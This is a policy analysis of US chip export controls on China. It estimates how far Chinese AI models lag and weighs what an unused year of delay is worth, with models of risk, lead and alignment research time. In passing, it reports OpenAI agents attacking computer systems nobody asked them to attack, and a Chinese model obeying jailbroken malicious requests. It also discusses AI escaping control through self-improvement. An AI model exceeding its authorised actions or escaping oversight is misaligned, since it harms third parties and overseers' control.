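# What a year of delay in a rival's AI capabilities is worth if unused

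## Measuring the delay and stating the claim

Chip controls are government limits on selling or renting out advanced AI chips, and on selling the machines that make them. The United States has applied such limits to China since October 2022. AI developers need large amounts of compute (chips and the computing time they provide) to train and run models. A Chinese developer that cannot get enough compute should reach a given level of capability later than it otherwise would. Supporters and critics of the controls disagree about what that delay is worth, but many on both sides assume that the extra time has value only if somebody uses it for alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend), for defences in society such as patched software and disease surveillance, or for an international agreement. Judging that assumption requires some idea of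 how long the delay is, which nobody can read directly off a chart of Chinese and American models.

### What the controls do

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began to require export licences for chips above a limit that combined computing power with the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, responded with the H800, a chip with slower links that stayed within the limit, and Chinese firms bought it until BIS closed the loophole in 2023. In an early-2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, said his company had noticed early on that developers could train models in ways that made the slower links matter less. Amodei also thought the controls were not designed to stop a lab from collecting a few tens of thousands of chips,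 which smugglers can supply, but that they could work at the scale of a million.

How long a restriction lasts depends on what it withholds. The owner of a data centre can cut off a tenant at once, but a chip that has reached China can keep training models, and a chipmaking machine can keep producing chips. Amodei therefore worried less about renting than about sales. American rules also covered renting last, after sales of chips and machines.

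Policy both tightened and loosened in between. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence even for chips they receive in another country, a requirement that BIS restated in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

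The United States began to loosen its controls in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip well above the old limit but a generation behind Nvidia's best. A BIS rule formalised this on 15 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse such licences and began deciding case by case. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, submit the chips for independent testing in the United States and check who will use them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists a further condition: the total processing power of the exported chips may not exceed half of what suppliers ship to customers in the United States.

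The rule in force since 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, and BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get round the limits on shipments. The details are in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence, anywhere in the world, for advanced chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure for chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of AI training. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain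 a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the terms may still change.

Enforcement has been weaker than the rules as written. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The department had earlier stalled Megaspeed's listing for months, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy. Any measurement of Chinese AI so far therefore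 reflects controls with large gaps.

### Delay, lead and slack

Suppose that an American lab reaches some capability in month 24. Without controls, a Chinese lab would reach the same capability in month 30. With controls, it gets there in month 42. The *delay* is the difference that the controls make to the Chinese lab's date: 42 minus 30, or 12 months. The *lead* is the time between the two labs' arrivals, whatever the cause: 42 minus 24, or 18 months. Six of those 18 months would have existed anyway. In general, as long as the controls do not change the leader's own date,

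lead with controls = lead without controls + delay.

Outside observers can roughly measure the lead by comparing models, but the delay can only be estimated, because month 30 is a hypothetical date that assumes the controls never existed.

A third quantity, *slack*, is the part of the lead that the leader could use to go slower and still arrive first. In the example, the ceiling is just under 18 months. A sensible government would stop well short of that, because it does not know exactly where the rival stands and the rival may gain ground by stealing or copying. If it insists on staying six months ahead, the slack is 12 months. Without controls, the lead would have been six months, and the same safety margin would have left no slack. So in this example all of the slack comes from the controls, even though a third of the lead does not. *Spending the lead* means deliberately slowing work on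 capabilities to do safety work first.

The slack belongs to a country as a whole, because if Anthropic alone paused for a year, OpenAI or Google would pass it long before a Chinese lab did. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei answered that a single law can bind all the Western companies, whereas nothing comparable binds the United States and China. The main argument against such a law had been that China would jump ahead, and Amodei accepted that this is correct as long as the two countries are level.

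### How far behind Chinese models are

The most exact recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). Open-weight models, which include the leading Chinese ones, are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each one, Raschka took its score on an index that combines many tests and counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time, stood at 368.

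The same model was only 64 days behind on the day of its release, 4 November. A model's score doesn't change after release, so its lag grows by a day every day until the next release, and launch-day figures make the follower look closer than it usually is. At launch, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Brookings, the Washington think tank, puts it at "several months or more". The estimates differ partly because observers count different things. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and noted that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If American labs hold back their best models for longer than Chinese labs do, the lag between the labs themselves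 is longer than 93 days. A single overall index also averages over skills, so the lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, may differ from the overall lag.

It is unclear how much of this delay the controls caused. In Raschka's table, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on the same date, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon faces no chip controls, so a company can evidently trail by six months for other reasons, such as a late start, different priorities or a weaker research team.

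Brookings attributes Chinese labs' compute shortage to limited capital as well as the controls. It compares Alibaba's plan to invest about $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone. Some of that difference would remain if the controls were lifted, but the controls may also cause part of it, since investors put less into a lab that cannot buy chips.

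Other factors shorten the lag and hide some of the effect. A trailing lab can study what the leader did and train its own model on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when one lab made an advance and jumped ahead. In each era, open models took about half as long to catch up with the first closed model as they had in the era before. On this account, the gap opens and closes in cycles, so its measured size depends on when in the cycle one looks. A forecast of the lag can also combine the effects of several policies. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under the combined pressure of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

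The formula above can be used to check large claims about the delay. If the lead is 93 days and the controls caused 12 months of delay, then without controls Moonshot would today be about nine months ahead of every American lab. If the lead is instead Wang's six to nine months, Chinese labs would be three to six months ahead. That is possible but hard to believe of labs that are short of money and learn partly by copying. The controls as the United States has enforced them so far have probably delayed the Chinese models that people can use by less than a year. It is more plausible that tighter controls could produce a year of delay from 2027 on.

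### What tighter controls could do

Rhodium Group's analysis is the best available guide to that. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two American policies. In the first, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on renting and smuggling chips and withdraw the H200 licences. The outcome for 2030 depends heavily on how many advanced chips Chinese factories make.

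| US compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production stays weak | 2030, if it grows well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Robust enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement would double the ratio in 2027, from 6 to 12. The firm thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and because its technology advisers' influence varies.

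Converting the ratios to months requires an assumption about growth. Suppose the stock of compute available to Chinese firms doubles every year and the American stock is the same under either policy. Then a policy that halves the Chinese stock sets it back by one year. This is equivalent to raising the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 6 to 12. Under these assumptions, the difference between the two rows of the table is about 9 months in 2027. By 2030 it is about 21 months if Chinese chip production stays weak and about 9 months if it grows well. If the Chinese stock more than doubled each year, the same ratios would correspond to fewer months.

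These figures measure the delay in months of compute, and the delay in capability may be shorter or longer. Distillation and borrowed methods shorten it by letting a lab do more with the chips it has. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American compute advantage at about nine to one and argued that it matters more than a research lead of a few months. As AI systems do more of the research, whoever has more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If Parrack is right, a given compute ratio will produce a longer delay in 2028 than it did in 2024. Both rows of the table include some controls, so the difference between them is the effect of strict rather than loose enforcement. The full delay, compared with a world with no controls, would be larger.

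### Why a year covers more than it used to

A twelve-month delay keeps the rival twelve months behind where it would have been. The resulting gap in capability depends on how fast AI is improving, and AI improved faster in 2026 than before.

Much of the evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI released its own record of this loss, which its chief scientist Pachocki presented in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to this record. Cotra and Denain reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining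 loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. An improvement that used to take a year now takes about 51 days. If these rates are taken literally, a one-year delay today would set a rival back as far as a seven-year delay would have under the old trend.

The ratio of seven overstates the change, because the old slope understates the old rate of progress. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to solve problems and write code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the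 same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also mentions a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. Models became far more capable in those years by other means.

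The jump may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of postponed research then produced gains all at once. If so, the steep line would flatten again when the backlog runs out.

METR also studied progress at Anthropic with a capability index, which avoids some of these problems and counts gains from every stage of training. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If we use two as the safer multiplier, a year of delay now covers about as much ground as two years did at the earlier pace.

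Because of the multiplier, a lag can halve in days while the gap in capability barely changes. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. If the frontier was moving twice as fast by late 2026, those 64 days held about as much progress as 128 days did in January 2025. Faster progress also makes a delay harder to use, because a year gives parliaments and treaty negotiators the same time to act even if AI improves twice as much during it.

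### The claim

The strongest form of the claim that unused time is worthless starts from the premise that a powerful AI system is dangerous if it arrives before researchers know how to align it, software makers have fixed the flaws it can find, and governments have agreed on limits. A later date helps only if those preparations are further along by then. Controls don't delay the leader's system, so whatever danger comes with the first such system still arrives in month 24 of the example. The rival's system arrives in month 42 instead of month 30, but it does the same damage if nobody has prepared in the meantime. An unused delay is then worth nothing at best, because the controls also reduce American firms' sales and, according to critics such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, lead China to build up its own chip industry faster.

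The leader therefore has to do something with the time, and Amodei gave the best-known suggestion. "Let's say we're two years ahead," Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025. "Maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making sure that America's own systems are safe. In the terms used above, the leader would spend six months of a 24-month lead and keep 18. Amodei said that the controls give the United States a larger buffer by widening the gap, but warned that the plan might be futile.

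Amodei did not hold the claim in its pure form, though. In the same answer, Amodei gave another reason for staying ahead, which was doubt that China and other authoritarian countries would use powerful AI well. That reason applies even if no one slows down. If it is sound, every month in which such a government lacks a dangerous capability is worth something by itself.

By September 2026 Amodei was calling on developers to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". That time comes from slowing the leader, now called pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development. Rhodium Group summarises the position of Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls as being that America can risk pacing itself only if China slows down in parallel. Export controls slow China, which gives the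 United States room to slow down too, and pacing is a way to use that room. Parrack is less worried about losing speed and thinks pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall, but also treats failing export controls as one way the plan could go wrong.

A year of delay is "unused" here if nobody changes course because of it: the leader does not slow down, no one adds safety work or defences that they would not have added anyway, and no government negotiates differently. Researchers still publish and companies still patch their software during that year, as they would in any other, which makes it doubtful that an unused year is empty.

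The claim bundles together a question about value, a question about feasibility and a forecast. It helps to write them as parts of one sum:

value of the delay = V + p × U − C

V is what the year is worth if nobody uses it. U is the value that using it would add, which is above zero only if alignment research, societal defences or diplomacy can turn extra months into lower risk. p is the probability that anyone will use the year that way, and C is the downsides of the controls, including any extra speed they provoke in the race. Someone who says that time matters only if used is saying that V is zero. The benefit of the controls is then just p × U, so a person who doubts that American labs or the American government will ever slow down should oppose the controls, however much good a slowdown could do. If V is large, the same person can support them.

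## Valuing the year if nothing is done with it

V, the value of a year that nobody uses, could have two sources. A delay may shorten the time when the rival has a dangerous capability and society has no protection against it. The delay may also give the leader a worthwhile advantage even if the leader never slows down.

### Shortening the exposure

Suppose a Chinese lab builds an AI system that could cause a disaster, for instance by shutting down power grids, and society will not be prepared for it until five years later. If the chance of a disaster is 1% in each of those years, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If the controls delay the lab by a year and society is still ready on the original date, only four dangerous years remain, and the risk falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The delay removes about one percentage point of risk even though nobody used it for anything.

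That result assumes that society becomes ready on a fixed date. Suppose instead that governments and companies start to prepare only when the Chinese lab gets the capability, and then need five years. With the delay, the dangerous period starts and ends a year later, so the risk is still 4.9%. People do get one more year before the danger begins, which has some value.

Ending the count too early can hide the difference between the two cases. Suppose the dangerous period would have run from the start of 2030 to the start of 2035, and the delay moves its beginning to 2031. Someone who adds up the risk only to the start of 2035 finds four dangerous years instead of five and concludes that the delay removed one point, whether or not preparation waits for the lab. If preparation does wait, the dangerous period lasts until the start of 2036, so that point has only moved into 2035.

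Many real cases probably lie in between. If a year's delay pushes back the date of readiness by six months, the exposure falls to four and a half years and the risk to about 4.4%. The assumed yearly risk matters just as much. At 5% a year, the risk is 22.6% over five years of exposure and 18.5% over four, so a year's delay would reduce the risk by about four percentage points if the date of readiness stayed fixed.

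*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a more general version of the problem, where the risk is human extinction or an equally permanent loss. In its first model, the risk in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. Postponing an advance by a year then adds a year at the current level of risk without reducing the danger from the advance itself. In a second model, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. The multiplier represents safety policies and tools, which improve with time however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the yearly risks add up to 2, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e⁻², about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the sum is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. The units are arbitrary, but the second model shows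 how slower technological growth can lower the chance of catastrophe when safety improves with time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour faster development because, they argue, it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and richer societies give up more for safety. But they note that their basic result holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Chip controls don't meet that condition, because they slow one country's AI while the leader's AI, and the defences people build with it, keep advancing. The second model therefore fits chip controls better.

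Some dangers do not grow with exposure time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which grow with the time spent in a situation, from step risks, which come with the move into a new one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. If a lab's first superhuman system will either escape control within days or never do so, the number of years that pass afterwards does not affect the risk. Delay lowers that risk only if the lab takes the step more safely as a result, for instance because it can read another year of published safety research.

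### What decides when society is ready

Much of the dispute over unused time is about what determines when society will be ready. In a common case not covered by the two above, people start preparing when the *leader* gets the capability. In the earlier example, the American system arrives in month 24 and the Chinese one in month 30 without controls or month 42 with them. If the American system's arrival prompts preparations that take two years, society is ready in month 48. It is then exposed to the Chinese system for 18 months without controls and six months with them. The delay removes a year of exposure, as it would if the date of readiness were fixed.

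The events of 2026 fit this pattern. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model, and the makers of Firefox then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei cited the incident as one of two reasons for calling on the industry to slow down. American systems prompted both responses, and no Chinese model was needed to reveal the danger.

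Other preparations may still not begin until the rival has the capability. A defence ministry may not pay for protection against AI-guided Chinese drones until it sees them fly. Some preparations also take a fixed amount of time, whatever prompts them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, notes that more intelligence cannot bring an election forward or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. If such work is already under way, an extra year helps even if no one makes a new decision.

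The gain also depends on how much of the danger comes from the rival. A month with a Chinese model may carry more risk than a month with an American one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. Delaying such a release also protects against misuse by criminals and other governments.

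That protection lasts only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. The best American open-weight model trailed the best Chinese one by 84 days, according to Raschka's December figures. If Chinese releases were delayed by a year and American ones were not, the public would get a given capability about three months later. The remaining nine months of delay would protect only against the Chinese labs and their government.

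### Holding the advantage

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for a lead by comparing two scenarios for that year. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and disrupted Chinese distillation of American models, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American lab makes a large advance in 2028, China does not have it until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has left the gaps open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

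Anthropic wants the lead mainly so that democracies can write the rules for AI and keep a military edge. It expects armed forces to deploy new capabilities in areas such as drone swarms or hacking within "weeks, not years". It also expects a lead in AI to widen leads in semiconductors and biotechnology, attract allies and customers, and give Washington leverage over Beijing. Its most concrete example is Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before American companies had a comparable model to defend themselves.

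The hacking example is good evidence for V because the capability already exists and whoever has it first gains the advantage without any further policy. The argument about rules supports V only in part. Foreign customers who adopt American models also adopt some of the choices built into them, without any decision by the US government. But the essay also values the lead as "breathing room" in which democracies can set rules and norms, and that time is wasted unless someone uses it to write rules they would not have written anyway.

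The same caution applies to keeping options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND for the United States to spend money now to preserve its freedom of action, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. A longer lead is one way to do that. But an option has value only if somebody might take it, so this value belongs to p × U, and adding it to V would count it twice.

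Anthropic describes a continuing contest with no finish line. On this view, a lead is useful for as long as it lasts, so an additional year of delay gives roughly one more year of benefits from each capability. Those benefits may be smaller than expected from the size of the lead, because Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and security services. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends, since it competes with the labs that the controls hold back.

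Compute still matters after a rival has caught up in capability. Parrack points out that a country with nine times the chips can run roughly nine times as many AI workers, in offices or in the military. A chip shortage therefore limits how widely China can use a capability as well as how soon it gets one. Counting only the delay leaves out the controls' effect on how widely China can use AI.

### The argument for a decisive lead

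A stronger argument is that a lead could settle the contest for good. Bostrom called an advantage large enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the growth model above, claims that if AI improves itself very rapidly, a lead of "mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 survey of such views).

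The reasoning depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build more capable AI and, in its full form, designs and trains its successors without human help. By speeding up growth, self-improvement can turn a constant lag in time into an enormous gap in power. If AI research capacity doubles every year, a rival 12 months behind has half the leader's capacity. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lag amounts to 12 doublings, and the rival has about one four-thousandth of the leader's capacity. No one has observed growth that fast.

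In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei applied this reasoning to chips. He argued that if China can get millions of advanced chips, both China and the United States will have very powerful AI. If it cannot, only the United States and its allies will have it, at least for a time, and they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. He said it was unclear whether a world in which only they had such AI would last.

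The argument supports a year of delay less strongly than it first appears to. In the earlier example, the controls lengthen the American lead from six months to 18. The United States would have won without them if a three-month lead is decisive, and does not win even with them if a decisive lead takes two years. The delay changes the winner only if the threshold lies between six and 18 months, or if something else might shorten the lead. Parrack gives reasons to worry about such losses: failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a foreign government could eliminate much of the lead overnight by stealing a model. A longer lead leaves more room to absorb these losses and makes it less likely that China gets a decisive lead of its own.

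Rhodium Group says the fundamental question is whether full recursive self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the lead would be decisive. Jensen Huang, who headed Nvidia until November 2026, has treated self-improvement as another step in normal AI development.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the most careful reasons for doubt. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. It would then need a very large lead, and its rivals would try to stop it from getting one. They could steal models, since security at AI companies is at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five stops the best-resourced states. They could also sabotage or even bomb data centres. Dung and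 Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think any of this is conclusive, partly because AI may help companies protect themselves.

A decisive military advantage is even harder to gain over a nuclear power. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), AI provides one only if it undermines that country's ability to threaten retaliation. The attacker would need a way to find submarines or disable missiles that was reliable enough for its government to risk its own cities. *When AI builds itself* also predicts that physical and social bottlenecks will hold back the effects of self-improvement, and says that achieving it would not immediately change how factories produce things. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's "weeks, not years", unless the phrase applies mainly to software.

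Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that a government has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that very fast self-improvement makes a loss of control more likely. This objection matters especially for an unused year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, combined with continued export controls. A country that adopted such limits would give up the quickest route to a decisive lead, but keeping that route open carries the greatest risk that nobody will control the result. Any estimate of V that relies on a decisive lead therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that the leader stays in control without having slowed down.

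### If superintelligence is far off

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) disputes the argument's assumption about timing. It starts from a claim by Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and his co-author Tal Feldman that a lot depends on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, or stays on a plateau. If it accelerates, they would tighten the controls "to the limits of enforceability". Brookings agrees that this question matters but argues for the plateau. It argued in February 2026 that scaling had hit a wall, that leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a model with similar coding skills on domestic chips. If so, American suppliers would lose the top end of the world's biggest chip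 market under strict controls, with little gained in return.

The evidence since February points against a plateau in AI capabilities. *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. In September, Amodei attributed the acceleration since the summer mainly to AI helping to build AI. The Brookings argument still holds that if superintelligence is distant, a decisive lead in the next few years is unlikely. But that would remove only one source of V. Mythos Preview found dangerous flaws without being superintelligent, and a delay can shorten exposure to hacking tools like it.

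### Turning a model lead into power

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States should keep up with China but finds a step missing between having a better model and having military dominance. A country can lead in benchmarks and trail in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in institutions. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units as well as software. Bauschard thinks what matters is a specific gap that one side can exploit and the other cannot counter, such as being able to attack weapons systems without the defender's AI detecting it.

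This is a good objection to treating every month of lead as a month of superiority, but it weakens the case for the controls less than it seems to, because China is strong in manufacturing. Amodei argued in 2025 that if the two countries had equal AI, China might use its industrial base and focus on military applications to pull ahead. If factories matter as much as Bauschard thinks, an American lead in models does not bring dominance, but a Chinese lab that catches up could be more dangerous. Keeping China from reaching parity would then be worth more than extending an already comfortable American lead.

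Bauschard also warns that Beijing could see a growing American lead as a sign that time to act is running out. A March 2025 report by FP Analytics raised the possibility that Chinese leaders, believing American companies were close to human-level AI, might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. The belief that the lead will soon be decisive and permanent makes the lead attractive, but it also increases this danger. A delay that nobody uses to negotiate does nothing to correct that belief.

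### Whether the leader would use it well

The case for holding an advantage also depends on who holds it. Anthropic argues that elected governments should shape the rules for AI because authoritarian ones would use it for surveillance and repression, as China already does in Xinjiang. Few critics deny the repression, but they doubt that it is enough evidence of what an American government, or a small group inside it, would do with overwhelming power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this kind of misuse among the catastrophic risks of AI that works exactly as its owner intends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a state with a decisive advantage could impose a hierarchy on other states, which now have no ruler above them.

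Bauschard adds that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that governments will still command it. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei first says that Chinese projects will risk misalignment and then considers what happens if they avoid it. But the same condition has to apply to the United States, because someone who expects superintelligence to go badly whichever country builds it has little reason to care who gets it first.

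An estimate of the year's value should also subtract the benefits lost to the delay. Amodei says that the aim is to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should have the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Chip controls cannot cleanly separate military uses from beneficial ones. A year's delay may also hold back useful Chinese models for a year, and part of that loss would fall on people in China and others who rely on cheap open-weight models.

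### What each side has to assume

A supporter of the controls can hold that V is well above zero if just one of the sources works. The exposure argument requires only that some preparation follows the calendar or the leader's systems, and that the rival's systems add to the danger. The argument for an ordinary advantage requires a capability that gives its first owner an edge before others can counter it, and an owner who will use the edge better than the rival would. Claims of a decisive lead require much more: fast self-improvement, a threshold that the delay helps the leader to cross, security against theft and attack, control over the AI, and confidence in whoever controls it. If each of those five conditions had a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%.

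Someone who puts V at zero has to reject even the modest versions of the case that an unused year has value. They must believe either that preparation has to wait until the rival has the capabilities, or that the rival adds no danger that others do not already pose. They must also believe that an early advantage in areas such as hacking is useless or offset by its drawbacks. The Mythos episode makes this position hard to defend. V can still be negative for someone who thinks that a lead makes war likely or that American dominance would be as bad as Chinese dominance. Those are stronger arguments against the controls than the claim that unused time is worthless.

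## Testing whether the delay gives alignment research more time

Alignment researchers have until somebody builds the first AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if it does not do what its developers intend. If American labs are ahead, that system will be American, and slowing China does not delay it. But somebody also has to align the first Chinese system that powerful, and slowing China gives them more time to do it.

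### Two clocks

In the running example, the American lab arrives in month 24, and the Chinese lab in month 30 without controls or month 42 with them. The controls triple the American lead, but researchers who want to make the American system safe have 24 months in both cases.

They get more only if the American lab slows down. If it slows by s months and the Chinese lab arrives in month R, then

research time before the first dangerous system = the smaller of 24 + s and R.

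| Controls | Leader slows by | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Research time before the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 months | month 24 | month 30 | 24 months |
| Yes | 0 months | month 24 | month 42 | 24 months |
| No | 6 months | month 30 | month 30 | 30 months |
| Yes | 6 months | month 30 | month 42 | 30 months |
| No | 12 months | month 36 | month 30 | 30 months |
| Yes | 12 months | month 36 | month 42 | 36 months |

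If the leader slows by six months, researchers get 30 months with or without controls. But without controls, the leader uses up its whole lead, which few governments would accept, instead of arriving a year ahead of the Chinese lab. Controls also let researchers gain more time if the leader slows by more than six months, because without them the Chinese system arrives in month 30 whatever the Americans do. So the claim that time matters only if someone uses it is right when time is measured to the arrival of the leader's system.

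Researchers have 42 months instead of 30 before the Chinese system arrives, even if no American company slows down. For the last 18 of those months, they can study American systems as capable as the Chinese one will be. An unused year therefore gives alignment research more time, but only for the Chinese system. That time is useful if the American system has not already caused the catastrophe, researchers publish what they learn, and the Chinese lab applies it.

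A longer lead might also slow the leader without any formal decision. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because countries in a tight race abandon caution for fear of being overtaken. If so, American labs would take more care simply because Chinese labs were further behind. Anthropic likewise gives avoiding a neck-and-neck race in 2028 as a reason for tighter controls. The size of this effect depends on which competitors the American labs are watching, and their closest competitors are mostly American.

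### The competitor at home

Suppose a second American lab would reach the same capability in month 27. The first lab can now slow by at most three months before the second one passes it, so researchers get at most 27 months. This limit is the same whether the Chinese lab arrives in month 30, month 42 or never. Chip controls give a company acting alone more room to slow down only if its nearest competitor is a Chinese lab.

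If a rule slowed both American labs by six months, they would arrive in months 30 and 33. Researchers would have 30 months, and the United States would still be a year ahead of China. The value of the controls for alignment research therefore depends on a second, domestic policy, which the controls do nothing to bring about.

Some of the people who would be subject to such a policy want it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment Anca Dragan. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits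 on the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit that keeps the companies in their current order benefits whichever one is ahead, and the others will suspect this. The trailing companies would more readily accept a government rule with outside inspectors than an agreement that the leader drafted.

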